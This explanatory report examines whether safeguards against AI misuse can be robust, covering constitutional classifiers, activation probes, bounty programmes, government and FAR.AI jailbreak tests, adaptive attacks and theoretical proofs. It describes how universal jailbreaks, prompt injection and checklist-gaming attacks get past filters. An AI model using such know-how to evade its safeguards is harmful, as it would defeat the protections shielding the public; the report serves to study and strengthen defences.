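# Can Safeguards Against AI Misuse Be Made Robust?

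## What are misuse safeguards, and what would make them robust?

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop a user from getting harmful help from an AI model. The models discussed here are large language models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, which answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. The same chemistry knowledge can help a student or a poisoner, so developers train their models to decline some requests and add filters, monitoring and limits on who can use which capabilities. Some users try to get past these safeguards, and an input or series of inputs that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

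One early jailbreak of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was the "Do Anything Now" prompt, which was meant to make the chatbot ignore all its safety rules (Kumari, *Explained*, 2026). Developers have since aimed their strictest safeguards at biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI expected its coming models to be able to give novices meaningful help towards a biological threat (*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, 2025). In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

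### The path of a dangerous request

Suppose someone opens an ordinary account and asks a hosted model for laboratory instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. Because a hosted model runs on the developer's servers and the user sees only its output, the developer can inspect the request before the model answers, the answer before the user reads it, and the account afterwards.

The request may first go through an input classifier, which is a safety classifier that reads the user's messages. Safety classifiers are separate models, usually smaller than the main one, that block content they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes training them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that allow, for example, college chemistry homework but not the synthesis of chemical weapons. Running a second model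 on every message raised computing costs by 23.7% in the first version of the system. Anthropic cut this increase to about 1% with a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers the main model computes while producing an answer. The probe screens every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate classifier.

If the request gets through, the model itself may decline because of its refusal training. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, including virology, which gives it broad abilities but no safety rules. Developers then train it on sample conversations in which dangerous requests are refused, and they reward the replies that human raters or other AI systems prefer. This further training does not remove what the model learned about virology. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the large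 developers support, concedes that current safety training changes surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capabilities as they were. It also notes that a few dozen harmful training examples can sometimes undo the refusals, which suggests that the model still has the knowledge and does not need to relearn it.

Developers have a reason to leave potentially harmful abilities in a model, since the knowledge that could help someone modify a pathogen also helps with vaccines. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a clear example. In June 2026, the company released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners in cyber defence.

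If the model starts to comply, an output classifier checks the answer as it is written and can cut it off partway through. Some answers look harmless without the question, so Anthropic later merged its input and output classifiers into one that checks the question and answer together. This more than halved successful attacks in red-teaming, the authorised attempts to break a safeguard in order to measure and repair it. What the user sees after a block varies. With Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model.

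When OpenAI blocks an answer on a biological topic, it also runs an automated review, and a human reviewer steps in when needed. The company may then suspend the account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Developers can also search stored conversations. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these searches find patterns that real-time filters miss, but that many users would prefer that their conversations not be stored.

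If the same question comes from a vaccine laboratory, the laboratory's access tier matters. An access tier is the level of use permitted to a user based on who they are shown to be. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was working out how to give vetted institutions its most helpful models for biology. In cybersecurity, under its September 2026 plan for releasing a newer model, Astra, a small group of testers gets the advanced capabilities, while accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher-risk are refused a broader range of requests than ordinary users are.

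Developers call this layering defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) pictures it as stacked slices of Swiss cheese, with each slice covering holes in another. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, and the misses are unrelated, all three miss only one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). But if every attack that gets past one layer also gets past the others, the combined miss rate stays at one in ten, and two of the three layers add no protection. Whether the layers fail on different inputs therefore matters more than how many there are. Anthropic reports that its probe and its external classifier do catch different things.

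### Jailbreaks, and how to count them

Suppose a library offers its readers a chatbot and forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels. Any question that gets an ending out of it is a jailbreak. A narrow jailbreak works for one novel or a few, while a universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works for nearly all of them.

Developers worry most about the universal kind, and Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks by his team at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the reason. Seriously harmful projects take many exchanges with a model, so the attacker needs something that still works on the hundredth question. Anthropic adds a milder grade. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and a "minor" jailbreak gets into that margin and no further. (The library's chatbot lets slip that the butler has an alibi.)

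Testers need a more precise threshold than "nearly every" request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, since a method that worked on 70% of requests would not count but would be almost as useful to an attacker.

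That percentage is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output. If readers try a hundred times to get an ending from the library's chatbot and succeed four times, the rate is 4%. The figure is easy to misread in two ways.

An attack may get past a filter and still fail because the model gives only a vague answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore distinguishes a filter's block rate from the attack success rate. In its tests, the AI model grading the answers refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have understated the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

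Attackers can also try repeatedly. Anthropic reports that its first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If we assume for simplicity that each attempt has an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes fifty attempts has a probability of 1 − 0.956^50, or about 89%, of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans the account after five attempts, the probability drops to about 20%, at least until the attacker opens another account. A ban can therefore reduce the risk as much as a better filter can, but the success rate for single attempts doesn't measure the effect of bans.

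The false positive rate is the share of legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. It rises, for example, when the library's chatbot refuses to tell a reader who wrote a novel. Anthropic puts the rate for its newer system at 0.05% in a month of real traffic. That is small, but it would still mean 5,000 refusals in ten million harmless requests. Neither the false positive rate nor the attack success rate means much alone, because a chatbot that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a public test of safeguards, therefore pairs every hostile prompt with a benign one and publishes a score for each type.

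Robustness also depends on who is attacking. A reader who tries a list of old tricks on the library's chatbot poses a modest threat. An adaptive attacker designs her attack around the defence. She might spend a week learning which questions the chatbot's filter blocks, then write a new one to get past it. Timm and colleagues exclude from their tests any method that repeatedly queries the live target and adjusts to its responses. A model that passes has resisted known techniques and new combinations of them, but Timm and colleagues say that a pass does not guarantee security.

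### Three meanings of "robust"

"Robust" has at least three meanings in this debate, so people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a safeguard is robust.

A system is strictly robust if no input a user could send can make it give a harmful answer. This must hold for every answer the system might give to each input, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. One counterexample refutes a claim of strict robustness, and no ordinary amount of testing can establish it. For example, Timm and colleagues counted more than 100 million possible attacks built from 67 basic techniques, and ran 1,500 of them on each model. Anthropic says that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model.

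A safeguard is economically robust if finding a successful input takes more resources than an attacker has, counting money, time, skill and lost accounts. Robustness in this sense depends on the attacker, so the same filter may stop a casual user but only delay an intelligence service. It can also improve when strict robustness does not. Davies reports that his team broke every model it tried, but the time needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, an improvement of about fortyfold in the economic sense. However, this measures only the effort of whoever finds the jailbreak first. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it with almost no money, time or skill.

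Protective robustness means that too few attacks succeed to cause serious harm. A rough way to write it down is

expected extra harms per year = N × q × u

where N is the number of people who seriously try, q is the chance that one of them gets sustained, usable help past all the layers, and u is the uplift, the amount by which that help raises the chance of causing the harm compared with the other tools available. Take invented figures: 100 people try each year, 2% get through, and the help raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point. The result is 100 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02, or one extra harm in fifty years. Without the safeguard (q = 1) it would be one every year.

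Two people a year break this imaginary system, so it fails the strict test. Whether it passes the protective test depends on the harm. Most people would accept one ransomware attack on a single company in fifty years, but not one engineered pandemic.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 led to the model's brief suspension in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, write code showing how to exploit one. The safeguards were therefore not strictly robust. But when Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The uplift u was close to zero, and on this evidence so was the extra harm. Anthropic had a strong incentive to reach that conclusion, and it covers only one jailbreak. Still, comparison with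 other available models is the right test, and outsiders can repeat it.

The industry has begun to build this comparison into its jailbreak ratings. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale gives a jailbreak zero for capability gain if it offers nothing beyond what existing models and tools can do. A jailbreak's rating can therefore change while the model stays the same. In a post on its own rating scale, Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, but it rates zero today because every scanner detects it.

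### The main positions

Five positions recur in the debate, and some of them are compatible.

- Jailbreaks are permanent: Davies expects attackers to answer each improvement with something more sophisticated, and on this view nobody should plan on a model that cannot be broken.
- Safeguards need only raise costs, which is roughly how Anthropic defends Fable 5, whose classifiers it says make jailbreaks "very costly and high-effort to produce".
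- Developers should remove the capability, by filtering the training data or erasing the knowledge afterwards, so that the model has nothing to refuse.
- Control should move to the user's identity, because a security tester and a burglar may type the same request, and what separates them, as Anthropic puts it, is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".
- Safeguards on hosted models are pointless beside open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, since a user whom one company turns away can take the same question to a model that nobody is watching.

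## How well do the strongest safeguards hold up today?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed test results for two generations of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters trained from written rules. The results include figures for successful attacks, refusals and computing power used. Government and non-profit testers have also attacked several versions. Together with tests of rival models, these results show that the best safeguards now stop known jailbreaks and defeat most paid attackers, but expert teams that study one particular system still break it, sometimes within hours.

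### From written rules to a filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system designed to stop universal jailbreaks by one kind of attacker, a person without scientific training who wants to make a weapon and can't check the answers alone.

The researchers give the constitution's written rules to a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse requests, and have it write both permitted and forbidden questions and answers. They then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifier is trained on the same forbidden content in many forms. They also use a model to generate new attacks. Because the training examples are generated from the rules, Anthropic can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating the examples again.

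Users see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier has to judge it before it is finished. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The user will already have read some of the harmful text if the cutoff comes too late.

### The first bounty programme

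Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 of them actively took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got the questions answered. An AI grader scored each answer against a checklist of technical details. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards.

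The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

This is a strong result, but the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version, which produced the best-known figures. It cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5%, while refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing by 23.7%. But this version covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers tested it with automated attacks. The evidence that people could not break the classifiers therefore came from a different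 system than the evidence that the classifiers were practical to deploy. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full range of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of real traffic.

The bounty hunters' prompts also show that the classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than refusal training did. On a random sample of these prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers 16% of the time, and refusal training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier brought it down to 2%, and adding an output classifier brought it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had reworded their questions so heavily to get past the filters that many no longer asked for anything harmful.

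Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading checklist with reworded questions or very long answers, and the researchers believe that many of the results would have helped a real attacker much less than the scores suggest. On the other hand, the scores may understate what participants could have achieved, because the bounty paid out at half the detail of an unguarded answer, so they had little reason to look for anything better. One report seemed to succeed completely, until the researchers found that an error in the software around the classifier had let through up to 128 tokens after it had flagged the response.

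Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to relate these scores to real projects. Suppose a weapon takes ten steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each one, in line with the best participant's score of six out of ten. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and the independence assumption understates the attacker's chances. An attacker who fails at one step can also try again or look for that step elsewhere.

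### The second version

Further testing found ways past the original pair of classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much two such attacks lowered the quality of the model's answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% when asked plainly, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. That loss would seriously hinder an amateur who cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. But the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because it suggested that somebody could find a third that degraded the answers less.

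The single classifier that replaced the pair, called an "exchange classifier" because it reads question and answer together, was more robust but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers added a smaller model that first screens all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious. Many false alarms from the smaller model are acceptable because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal.

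The last change was to replace the small model with the probe. At each token it calculates

score = w · a + b

where a is the list of the main model's internal activations at that point, and w and b are weights learned in training. For one mid-sized model that the authors use as an example, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against some 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

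Such a probe is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges, and a dangerous exchange usually opens harmlessly. A probe trained to classify every token in it as dangerous would learn to flag harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token in proportion to e^score. A token with a score of 3 then counts about twenty times as much as a token with a score of 0, so training concentrates on the passages that look harmful. They also average the scores over sixteen tokens so that one odd word does not cause an answer to be flagged.

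In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The two complement each other because their errors are less alike than those of two separate classifiers.

The table compares the four designs. A "serious jailbreak" here is one that got at least half-detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

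| Design | Red-team queries | Serious jailbreaks found | Per million queries | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

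The new architecture clearly uses less compute than the older design. The usual comparison, from 0.38% to 0.05%, overstates how much it reduced refusals. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, which means much of the improvement came before the new architecture.

The last design is probably more robust than the first, but this is not firmly established. If the two were equally weak, we would expect about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, and there would be one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The researchers also changed the bounty's rules and questions between rounds. Still, 1,736 hours of work produced only one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, and nobody in the programme got all eight questions answered.

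Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty hunters had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding one. Many failed attempts by a mixed crowd are therefore a poor guide to what a few specialists can do.

### What happens after a block

Most filters end the conversation or return a refusal. Claude Fable 5 instead hands blocked requests to an older, less capable model, so a student whose harmless question triggers the filter still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Anthropic can therefore set the filter to catch more borderline requests without making the product useless. A malicious user who triggers the filter can get no more help than the older model can give. This works only while the older model's help is not dangerous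 in itself, which will become harder to ensure as today's strongest models become the fallback. It also does nothing about attacks that the filter does not detect.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with GPT-5.6, whose flagship version is called Sol. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6 gets better at cybersecurity* (2026), the system screens answers as they are generated and may pause a high-risk request while a more capable model reviews it. OpenAI also looks for patterns of misuse across accounts, which can distinguish an attacker from a security researcher when a single message isn't enough to tell. A stronger reviewer should miss fewer harmful requests and block fewer legitimate ones, but users have to wait for the review. During the preview, OpenAI warned customers that some legitimate requests would be delayed or blocked.

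### What government testers found

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards before and after release, often with the developer's cooperation. Davies says his AISI team finds attacks, reports them and works with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers the two tests behind the fortyfold rise in attack time that Davies describes. Both concerned biological misuse. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to attack the earlier model, but needed a new universal jailbreak for the later one. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

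The comparison covers two models in biology, the domain that developers defend most heavily, so it shows the progress of a determined developer rather than of the whole industry. AISI found safeguards much easier to break outside biology, sometimes on the same model. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and some harmful requests succeeded without a jailbreak.

More capable models were not much better at resisting attacks. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard science test accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This is encouraging because companies can choose to put in more effort, but it also means there is little reason to expect the problem to fade as models improve.

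AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give, so defenders cannot count on the loss of quality that Cunningham and colleagues measured. The timed comparison measured whether the model complied, and AISI notes that compliance does not show whether the information was correct or whether a novice could have used it.

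AISI's experts later found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well. It worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts on its own (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so attackers no longer have to search for them entirely by hand.

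### A price for each model

AISI's results are hard to compare across companies because its trends report does not name the models. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, created a public leaderboard to make such comparisons possible, which Timm and colleagues describe in a technical report. FAR.AI ran the same 1,500 attacks against four models. Each attack combined publicly documented techniques, chosen at random for 1,000 of the attacks and by an expert for the other 500. FAR.AI then calculated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

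*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a FAR.AI press release, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyberattacks alone, the cost for Grok was $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and puts the cost for those models above $14,200.

These figures are the cost of finding a jailbreak for someone who already has FAR.AI's tools. Nobody sells jailbreaks at these prices, and whether such sums would deter anyone is a separate economic question. The figures are still useful for comparing models, because every model faced the same attacks. Some of the techniques that worked on the two weaker models came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI says a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

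FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside the ranking. It lists attacks that any leading model should withstand. At least one developer already defends against each attack in production, so a company that fails cannot claim that the problem is unsolved. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. But a model can pass by resisting only techniques that are already public, and the standard will become outdated unless FAR.AI keeps adding to it.

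The two winners may also have had an advantage. In its published method, Anthropic trains its classifiers on known jailbreaks and combinations of them, which is roughly what FAR.AI's toolkit produces, and FAR.AI had red-teamed earlier versions of the classifiers. If Fable 5's filters were trained the same way, the leaderboard's attacks resembled their training examples. The result is still informative, since Grok and Gemini failed against the same attacks.

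### What 1,500 failures can show

Suppose every attack has the same independent chance p of being a universal jailbreak. The chance that all 1,500 fail is (1 − p)^1500. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 0.002, so FAR.AI's result rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 0.2% per attack. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failures.)

However, the 1,500 attacks were not independent. They all combined the same techniques, about 60 in total, so a filter that recognises one technique will stop many of the attacks. If they provide only as much information as 100 independent attacks, the bound rises to 3%.

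The dollar figure needs a similar correction. If each attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker pays c/p on average to get the first success. After n failures and no successes, the largest plausible p is 3/n, so the average cost could be as low as nc/3, a third of what the failed search cost. If the whole search cost $14,200, the results support an average cost above roughly $4,700. FAR.AI's estimate that an attacker would likely have to spend more than $14,000 may well be right, but a search that found nothing cannot establish it with that confidence. Even $4,700 is about eighty times the figure for Grok.

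The more serious limit is that p applies only to a particular way of choosing attacks. In FAR.AI's own results, for example, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. Expert-guided attacks apparently found 385 and 231, since these figures and the random-search ones add up to FAR.AI's reported totals.

| Model | Success rate, 1,000 random attacks | Success rate, 500 expert-guided attacks |
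|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% |

Judging by the random attacks alone would have underestimated the danger to Grok by a factor of twelve and to Gemini by a factor of about twenty-five. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore put an upper limit only on this expert's success rate with this toolkit. The test excluded adaptive attackers by design. Such an attacker would learn from each reply and might invent a technique outside the toolkit. Her chance of success would change with each attempt, and other people's failures, however many, can't put a firm upper limit on it.

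Even a low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring if a successful attempt can be reused. Anthropic's final bounty round produced one serious jailbreak, a rate of 0.0005% per query. Finding it took 30 hours, but the method then worked on most of the test questions.

### Why two tests of GPT-5.6 disagree

GPT-5.6 is the clearest case of a model that passes one good test and fails another. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any domain. But AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the model's launch, according to a summary of OpenAI's July 2026 system card by the security website Penligent. Some took only hours to develop.

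Most of the disagreement comes from differences in who attacked and what they knew. AISI's team had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning it could see or control parts of the system that are hidden from ordinary users. It could also design its attacks around GPT-5.6, whereas FAR.AI's toolkit was not tailored to any one model. Timing may matter too. AISI tested before the launch, when OpenAI could still fix the problems AISI found, while FAR.AI published its results on July 29, almost three weeks after OpenAI published the system card.

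FAR.AI's result does not show that OpenAI had fixed the problem AISI found. AISI had kept finding something in the next round despite patches between rounds, and a toolkit of public techniques would be unlikely to rediscover a new attack built by specialists. Still, an ordinary criminal could not easily repeat AISI's result, because they lack the access, probably lack the skill, and risk losing the account with each failed attempt. In the terms used earlier, GPT-5.6 is not strictly robust, but it is economically robust against people who rely on known methods. Neither test shows how it would fare against a skilled outsider with several weeks to work on an attack.

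OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (measured in units of Nvidia's A100 chip), according to its system card. At an assumed rental price of $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, or seventy times FAR.AI's budget. AISI's experts still found more jailbreaks, so computing power on this scale did not replace people who knew what to look for.

OpenAI answers that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards place barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who completes one step should fail at another. This defence is reasonable against narrow jailbreaks but weaker against a universal one, because it then relies on barriers that do not depend on the content of a single exchange, such as account monitoring.

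The comparison applies to at most one version of the model. In August, OpenAI released another version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tools. OpenAI says both have the same safeguards, but the same filter can perform differently with a different model.

### How published defences fare against adaptive attackers

The gap between fixed and adaptive tests is an old problem in machine learning. For a decade, researchers published defences to protect image classifiers from deliberately altered pictures, and other researchers regularly broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that work on language models has repeated the mistake. Designers test most new defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or a generic automated attack with a small budget, and report attack success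 rates near zero.

A team that included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attacked twelve published defences, using methods chosen and tuned for each one. They used several kinds of automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the papers introducing the defences had mostly reported rates close to zero. Against two defences that add or repeat instructions to keep a model on task, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the tuned attacks more than 95%. Attacks succeeded 98% of the time against a third defence, which adds a specially optimised prompt to block harmful requests.

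Those percentages do not apply directly to Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. Several of the twelve defences guard against prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads. Stopping a user who wants forbidden help is a different problem. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence in isolation and gave the attacker ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A commercial system combines several layers of defence, and its operator can ban an attacker partway through an attack.

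Their lesson about evidence does carry over. A near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks was almost useless for predicting how well an adaptive attacker would do. This applies to Sharma and colleagues' automated result, in which the success rate fell from 86% to under 5%, and to FAR.AI's two results of zero. Anthropic's bounty programmes are better evidence, because participants could study the system's responses and change their approach, with money at stake. AISI's tests are the most demanding, and every system has failed them.

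### Results that go out of date

Developers can change the safeguards on a hosted model at any time, without renaming the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, runs a tracker that records which biological requests the leading models refuse. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies keep adjusting the filters around their models. Published results, whether a successful jailbreak or a passed safeguard test, may therefore be out of date.

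Grok's poor showing may already be out of date. In *Biosecurity at the frontier* (September 2026), xAI reported that its next model, Grok 4.6, did best in an outside company's test of whether models refuse disguised and hazardous biological tasks while still completing routine ones. This is the developer's own account of the test, and refusing a prepared set of disguised requests is much easier than withstanding an attacker who adapts. Still, the result suggests that a company can improve quickly once it tries, which fits AISI's view that robustness follows effort.

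Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, has since launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker covering 17 benchmarks and several newer models. The models differed most on prompt injection, where attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open-weight model from Nvidia. On misuse, iAfrica reports that the tracker found safeguards against chemical and biological requests weaken under sustained pressure, but it gives no figures. Fifteen attempts is also a light test by the standards of the bounty programmes, where people worked for thirty hours or more before finding an attack that succeeded.

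## Do mathematical proofs show that jailbreaks are permanent?

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, but those results can't establish whether the next system will have one. Since 2023, several teams have tried to settle the question with mathematical proofs. Their theorems vary widely in quality. The best show that some kinds of safeguard can't be strictly robust, but most don't establish how much work an attacker would need to break them.

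### A model as a mixture of good and bad

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study a model on its own, with no filters around it. They describe it as a mixture of two components, which we can picture as two imaginary writers. One produces text with some unwanted behaviour, and the other produces acceptable text. Before the user types anything, the bad writer has weight α (alpha), so the model gives any piece of text the probability

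P = α · P_bad + (1 − α) · P_good

Refusal training makes α small. Training text comes from many sources, so one can sort them into a worse group and a better group and treat each as one writer, even though developers do not build models from two parts.

A prompt is evidence about which writer is at work. Suppose one in a million letters to a newspaper comes from a crank. One odd sentence proves little, but after a page of odd sentences the editor will expect the next one to be odd too. In the model, a prompt s changes the odds of the bad writer against the good one to

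odds = α / (1 − α) × P_bad(s) / P_good(s)

Let each sentence of a well-chosen prompt add β (beta) to the natural logarithm of these odds. For small α, after n sentences,

log-odds ≈ ln α + nβ

If α is one in a million and β = 1, ln α is −13.8, so the attacker needs about 14 sentences to bring the odds to even. Each time training makes the bad writer ten times rarer, the attacker needs only ln 10, or about 2.3, more sentences.

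The theorem itself requires more than even odds. Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and assume that the bad writer averages γ or worse, whatever the prompt, where γ (gamma) is a negative number. They prove that for any margin ε above zero, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that this many sentences are enough:

n = (1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

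For the same α and β and a margin of 0.1, this gives 13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 17.5, which rounds up to 18 sentences. The extra sentences move the odds from even to about 40 to 1, where the good writer has too little weight to raise the average much. The proof draws the prompt from the bad writer because that writer's sentences add more than β each on average.

Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't stop the attack. If the system generates k answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln k / β more sentences, or 4.6 more for 100 answers when β = 1. If the developer puts standing instructions before every conversation, the attacker's prompt must grow roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the good writer, so the attacker has to write more in total than in a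 single message.

Wolf and colleagues also estimated these quantities for Llama 2, a family of open-weight models from Meta. They put ln(1/α) between 18 and 30, which makes the bad writer between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. But β was between 5 and 20, so a few sentences were enough to change the model's behaviour. In one experiment, the estimates implied that it would take about three sentences, which was close to the observed number. Standing instructions delayed the change by about one sentence.

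Their estimate of β was also five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the same kind of model before that training. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out. Suppose training cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million and raises β from 1 to 5. The even-odds point then falls from 6.9 sentences to 2.8, so the attack gets shorter even though the behaviour has become a thousand times rarer.

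These measurements are less worrying for catastrophic misuse than they look. They tested two attitudes, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and a model that has adopted a malicious attitude may still not know how to grow a pathogen. The theorem also guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, whereas a weapon-maker needs long and accurate answers. Wolf and colleagues note that the same mathematics could be applied to paragraphs, but with different values of α and β.

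A real system can fall outside the theorem in several ways. The authors note that limiting prompt length would work in principle, but with the Llama 2 values the limit would have to be about two sentences, which would make the model useless for most tasks. The attacker also needs prompts that resemble the bad writer's text, and the authors acknowledge that nobody has direct access to that writer in real applications, though a stand-in worked in their experiments. The theorem also describes only what the model generates. If a separate classifier reads the answer and blocks it, the user gets nothing, even if the bad writer has taken over completely.

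### Jailbreaks as geometry

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without the two writers. They split a prompt into a concept, such as the ending of a detective novel, and a query, the way of asking for it. The attacker may change the query but not the concept. Each concept has many possible answers, some harmful and some safe. Su and colleagues assume that safety training makes the harmful answers less likely but eliminates none.

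They count a prompt as a jailbreak when the harmful answers together have a probability of at least p. They then suppose that by rewording the query the attacker can shift the model's answer probabilities by a distance of up to ε. Such an attacker finds a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ_s × (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1)))

where n is the number of possible answers, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a is larger when more of the answers are harmful. The remaining term, γ_s, measures how heavily training has concentrated the model in the safe region that the attacker cannot reach, compared with a model placed at random.

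The proof represents each way of distributing probability among n possible answers as a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions. When n is large, almost all of the space lies very close to the border of the harmful region, unless that region is tiny. A small change to almost any distribution is then enough to move it across the border.

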